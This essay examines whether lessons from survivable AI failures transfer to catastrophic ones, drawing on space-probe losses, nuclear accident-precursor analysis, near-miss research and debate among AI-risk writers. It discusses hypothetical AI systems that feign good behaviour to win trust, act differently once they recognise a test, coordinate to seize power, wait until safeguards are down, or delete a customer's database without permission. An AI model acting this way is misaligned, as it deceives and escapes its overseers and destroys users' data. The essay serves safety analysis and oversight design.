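Survivable failures can teach a lot about fatal ones if both have the same causes and people can still fix the system afterwards. Researchers disagree about how far this holds for advanced AI. Nuclear regulators routinely use small failures to estimate the chance of a meltdown, and AI developers could do something similar if they kept the right records.

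### The first critical try

People who worry about losing control of AI often say that humanity has to succeed on the "first critical try". A try is critical if failure makes another try impossible. The usual example is the first time anyone runs an AI system that could overpower humanity. If that system has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to retrain it.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026), a founder of MIRI and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, compares this to launching a space probe. One of his examples is Viking 1, which worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Nobody could go and repair it, so its engineers had built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update they sent to help its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could no longer receive a correction,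 and the engineers never regained contact.

His other spacecraft is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in 1992. NASA had experience with earlier probes, knew the relevant physics very well, and tested this one on the ground, but no test on Earth had reproduced its eleven months of weightless flight. NASA lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during those months, and exploded when the engine restarted.

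Yudkowsky accepts that NASA learned a lot from earlier missions and that Mars Observer might have failed sooner without those lessons, but he argues that NASA had not learned enough. He expects AI to be harder because developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood valves and fuel. Developers also have to learn from systems too weak to kill everyone, which differ in many ways from a system that could. In his analogy, you can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten.

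These cases show that experience and careful testing can fall short, but they don't show how often, because Yudkowsky chose them for their failures. The Moon landing was a complex project that succeeded on the first try. One reader pointed out that Viking 1 is a weaker example than Mars Observer. Viking 1's engineers made the fatal mistake on Earth, where a better test could have caught it, whereas Mars Observer's leak became dangerous only in flight.

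### Learning something and learning enough

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano had already replied to an earlier version of the argument. He accepts that there will be a first critical try but rejects the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from failures before it. He thinks Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims.

Christiano points out that researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, as well as unmet standards for understanding a model's internal workings. Both let them measure progress before anything dangerous exists. Researchers can also study in advance how a model might fake good behaviour. Developers train models continuously as the models become more capable, so he sees no need for one drastic leap from weak systems to strong ones. He also expects AI to speed up safety research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

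His main worry is about institutions. If a probe explodes, its makers have to find out why before they can sell another. But a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so "reality doesn't force us to solve the problem".

In his 2026 post, Yudkowsky denies ever wanting people to ignore experiments and rely on theory. A commenter named Ryan replied that this leaves a disagreement about how well lessons from weaker systems transfer to stronger ones. Ryan thought the post's historical examples could not settle that question for AI. This seems right, since knowing that NASA's lessons fell short on one mission doesn't let us predict how well lessons from one AI model will apply to the next.

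Marks had objected years earlier that talk of a first critical try "downplays the importance of trial-and-error". In a comment on the 2026 post, he agreed that there will be critical tries but said work on weaker AI systems can substantially change the chance of surviving them. How much this work helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones.

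When a task allows only one try, the chance of failure depends on how hard the task is and how much the real attempt differs from the practice. Having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. The first sip from any bottle of water is in a sense a critical try, because the water could be poisoned, but the chance is tiny. One commenter noted that both sides in a war get only one try, and one of them often wins.

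Gradual progress doesn't always make practice useful. If you fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, it is little comfort that a weapon with a tenth of the yield did not. But deflecting small asteroids would be good practice for deflecting a larger one, because asteroids move predictably and the method would be much the same.

Small satellites called cubesats provide some evidence that lessons from one launch carry over to later ones. According to a former aerospace engineer who commented on Yudkowsky's post, about half of those launched up to 2009 never made contact or stopped working within days. The share later fell to around a fifth. The engineer attributes most of the improvement to companies that launched many copies of the same satellite and to ready-made parts that had already flown. This account comes from a forum comment and its figures are rough, but it suggests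 that builders learned most from earlier launches when they reused the same design.

### How many critical tries will there be?

In another comment on the post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo treats being "first" as a matter of degree. If ten identical capsules have carried astronauts safely, the eleventh flight is barely a first try, even with new astronauts. He thinks a powerful AI system would be much closer to a true first, partly because each new model combines many changes that developers have tested only at small scale.

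Kokotajlo also expects several critical tries, since each generation of AI may help build the next. If there were only one, and people were no more overoptimistic than usual, he would guess about a two in three chance of success. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of surviving both is 4/9, or 44%.

Over many tries, the lessons have to reduce the risk quickly enough. Suppose the chance of failure is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. Each try is safer than the last, but the chance of surviving $n$ of them is

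$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \dots \times \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1} ,$$

which shrinks towards zero. If the risks were instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving every try would never fall below one half.

People might also avoid some critical tries altogether. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, focuses on situations where an AI system has a real option to take control and people are relying on it to refuse. People could end up in that position in several ways, some easier to avoid than others.

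| Who could disempower humanity | How people might avoid this |
|---|---|
| One AI system acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single system |
| Several systems working together | Rely less on AI to guard against AI, and stop systems from coordinating |
| Many systems seizing power separately within a short time | Very hard, because the systems don't need to communicate |
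| Many systems doing so over a long time | Notice and contain each attempt before the next |

If no AI system could take control alone, people would survive one system's attempt and could learn from it. However, guarding against a very capable system may require other capable systems, and together they could have the power that a single system lacked. Even without a plan, the systems might act at about the same time if a war or disaster suddenly made success more likely for all of them.

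### Safe tests and dangerous choices

Carlsmith calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Because tests have to be safe, developers can use only safe inputs to prepare the system for dangerous ones, where it has a chance to cause a catastrophe.

Predicting behavior in a situation that has never occurred isn't always difficult. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the opportunity, though the friend has never had one. An AI system also has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters, not on every input someone could invent.

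Carlsmith identifies five problems that make it harder to learn about fatal AI failures from survivable ones. Developers may be unable to tell whether the system's behaviour is good, even in a safe test. Even if they can, they may be unable to train it to behave better. They can't yet create some of the situations they would like to test, such as one in which somebody really has cured cancer. The system may be trying to mislead them, and they can't see clearly how it makes decisions. Safe tests also become scarcer as systems become more capable. For example, an AI that can break into most computers has a dangerous option almost wherever it runs.

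He considers deliberate deception the hardest of these. A system that has learned to cheat on its tasks won't necessarily try to take over the world, so some ordinary training mistakes may be survivable. If a system behaves well only to win people's trust, its record in safe tests doesn't show what it will do with a dangerous option. But if developers can rule out such deception, they can study how behaviour changes between safe situations and use that to predict behaviour in dangerous ones. Success on the first dangerous input would then be some evidence that the method works, and the trusted system could help with the next.

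Carlsmith thinks all this requires a mature science of how AI systems generalise, which doesn't exist yet. He is fairly hopeful that researchers can build one, because they can run far more experiments on an AI system than on a person, and AI can do much of the work. His argument makes progress look possible, but doesn't show that it will come before the first dangerous input.

### What a lesson needs in order to transfer

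Small and large failures have to share causes. If $p$ is the chance of a catastrophe, $c$ is the share of that risk whose causes also produce small failures, and $f$ is the share of those causes that developers' fixes remove, then the remaining risk is

$$p\,(1 - c f) .$$

Suppose $p$ is 10% and $c$ is 0.8. Perfect fixes for every small failure would still leave a risk of 2%. If only half of the fixes also work against fatal failures, the remaining risk is 6%. Leaded petrol is an example of a low $c$. Engines ran more smoothly on it, and no laboratory engine test could have revealed harm that took decades of large-scale use to appear.

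$f$ will also be low if the system behaves differently when the stakes rise. A valve works the same way however important the mission is, but an AI system might act differently if it recognises the differences between tests and deployment, or if it gains options that no test included. Long use could also change its behaviour. For example, a large group of AI agents that spend months reading and debating one another's ideas could reach different conclusions from a single agent in a short test.

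Finally, the means of correction have to survive the failure. Engineers could have sent Viking 1 another update after almost any other mistake, but the one they made cut off contact with the lander. For an AI system, the means of correction include monitoring, the off switch, a saved copy of the previous version and staff willing to use them. The low-stakes bound on total loss also assumes that retraining still works.

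Methods of correcting failures can also stop working without anyone noticing. If an executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, they may fix some faults, but they may also let the software fail silently, which makes the product worse even though fewer errors appear. Training a model against every failure that reviewers notice can likewise fix some faults and hide others. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger, and a fall in the number of visible failures is consistent with either.

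### Estimating a meltdown from partial failures

Nuclear engineers can't wait for meltdowns to learn how likely they are. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied accident precursors, which are events that could have been the first steps towards a meltdown. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, analysts rank these events by their calculated chance of leading to reactor core damage. Most reported events are minor. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports from 2024. Analysts screened out 141 of them and examined the other 24 as potential precursors.

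The calculation starts from what actually went wrong and asks what else would have had to fail. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the operators have a one in ten chance of not restoring power in time. The chance of core damage, given the loss of power, is

$$\frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{25{,}000} .$$

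If a reactor loses outside power once every 25 years, this route leads to core damage about once in 625,000 years of operation. By the rule of three, a thousand reactor-years without a meltdown would show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000 per year. But those years would include about 40 losses of power and many generator tests, enough to estimate each number in the multiplication separately.

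The method also estimates the risk from faults that caused no trouble. Suppose one generator was broken for a month before a routine test revealed it. A loss of power during that month would have had a 1 in 500 chance of causing core damage. The chance of losing power in any given month is 1 in 300, so the broken generator added about 1 in 150,000 to the risk of core damage, even though the power never failed.

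The multiplication assumes that the two generators fail independently. If both are in a basement that can flood, then when one fails, the other is much more likely to fail too. If the second fails half the time when the first has failed, the chance of core damage rises from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 1,000. Analysts can allow for this if they know about the basement. They can't include a route to a meltdown that nobody has thought of, so the estimate may be too low even when every number in it is right.

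### Why people feel safer after a near miss

Without such a calculation, people often draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define near misses as events in which chance helped avert a failure. They argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from near misses.

In one of their experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on past failures. One group also read a paragraph about near misses, in which luck had prevented a failure. The extra paragraph led its readers to judge the risky choice more favourably and made them more willing to take it.

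This reaction can be partly reasonable. If a storm wrecks a vehicle either 10% or 50% of the time, and you think the two are equally likely, three safe trips should raise your probability for the lower risk from 50% to 85%. But if you already know the risk is 40%, three safe trips should not change your estimate. The experiment is worrying because both groups had the failure data, although people might reasonably have doubted that the data covered everything relevant.

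How people respond to a near miss seems to depend on how they interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. They found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger of later hazards and make riskier decisions. Seeing the same event as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect.

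Suppose a team has ten near misses, each with a one in ten chance of becoming a disaster. There is a 35% chance that all ten end safely, and the team may then count them as ten successes. A precursor analyst would instead add up the risks and conclude that the team should have expected one disaster.

Knowing about a danger doesn't help unless the knowledge reaches the people who need it. Another comment on Yudkowsky's post says at least two people had calculated how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. Officials considered the technical fix too expensive and prohibited those conditions in the manuals instead. But the control system did not display the figure operators needed to follow the rule, and a computer in another building had to calculate it.

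### What AI developers would have to record

For AI developers, the useful near misses are cases in which one safeguard failed, or a system attempted something dangerous, and something else prevented the harm. Suppose a coding agent runs 10 million times and tries to delete a customer's database without permission in 200 of those runs. An automatic check blocks 190 attempts, and a person stops 9 of the other 10. The last deletion goes through, but staff restore the data from a backup. Separate drills show that restoring a backup fails one time in 50. The chance of permanent loss per run is then about

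$$\frac{200}{10{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{10}{200} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{50} = \frac{1}{500{,}000{,}000} .$$

At 10 million runs a day, that would be one permanent loss every 50 days. A log of permanent losses alone would still be empty. The estimate is rough, especially because the human error rate comes from one mistake in ten cases, but the developer can see which number needs more data.

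To make this calculation, the developer needs the total number of runs and a record of every attempt, including those that the first safeguard blocked. A list of incidents like OpenAI's 2026 disclosures isn't enough. For each attempt, the record should show which safeguards worked, which failed, which were switched off, and which the attempt never reached. Reviewers should rate how bad the event could have been before they learn how it ended, so that a lucky escape doesn't look like a success.

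A saved copy of the system's state from just before the safeguard activated would be especially valuable. Developers could restart the agent from that point many times in an isolated environment, without the safeguard, and count how often it went on to cause serious harm. Nuclear plant operators can't replay a real emergency this way. The result would still depend on how realistic the environment was and whether the agent recognised it as a test.

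Developers would also have to record which safeguards fail together. If an agent that deletes a database also deletes its backup half the time, the last factor in the example changes from 1/50 to 1/2, and expected losses rise from one every 50 days to one every two days. Unlike a generator, an AI system with bad intentions could wait until several safeguards were down. If it made no attempt before then, the log would contain no near misses, and the first number in the multiplication would be zero.
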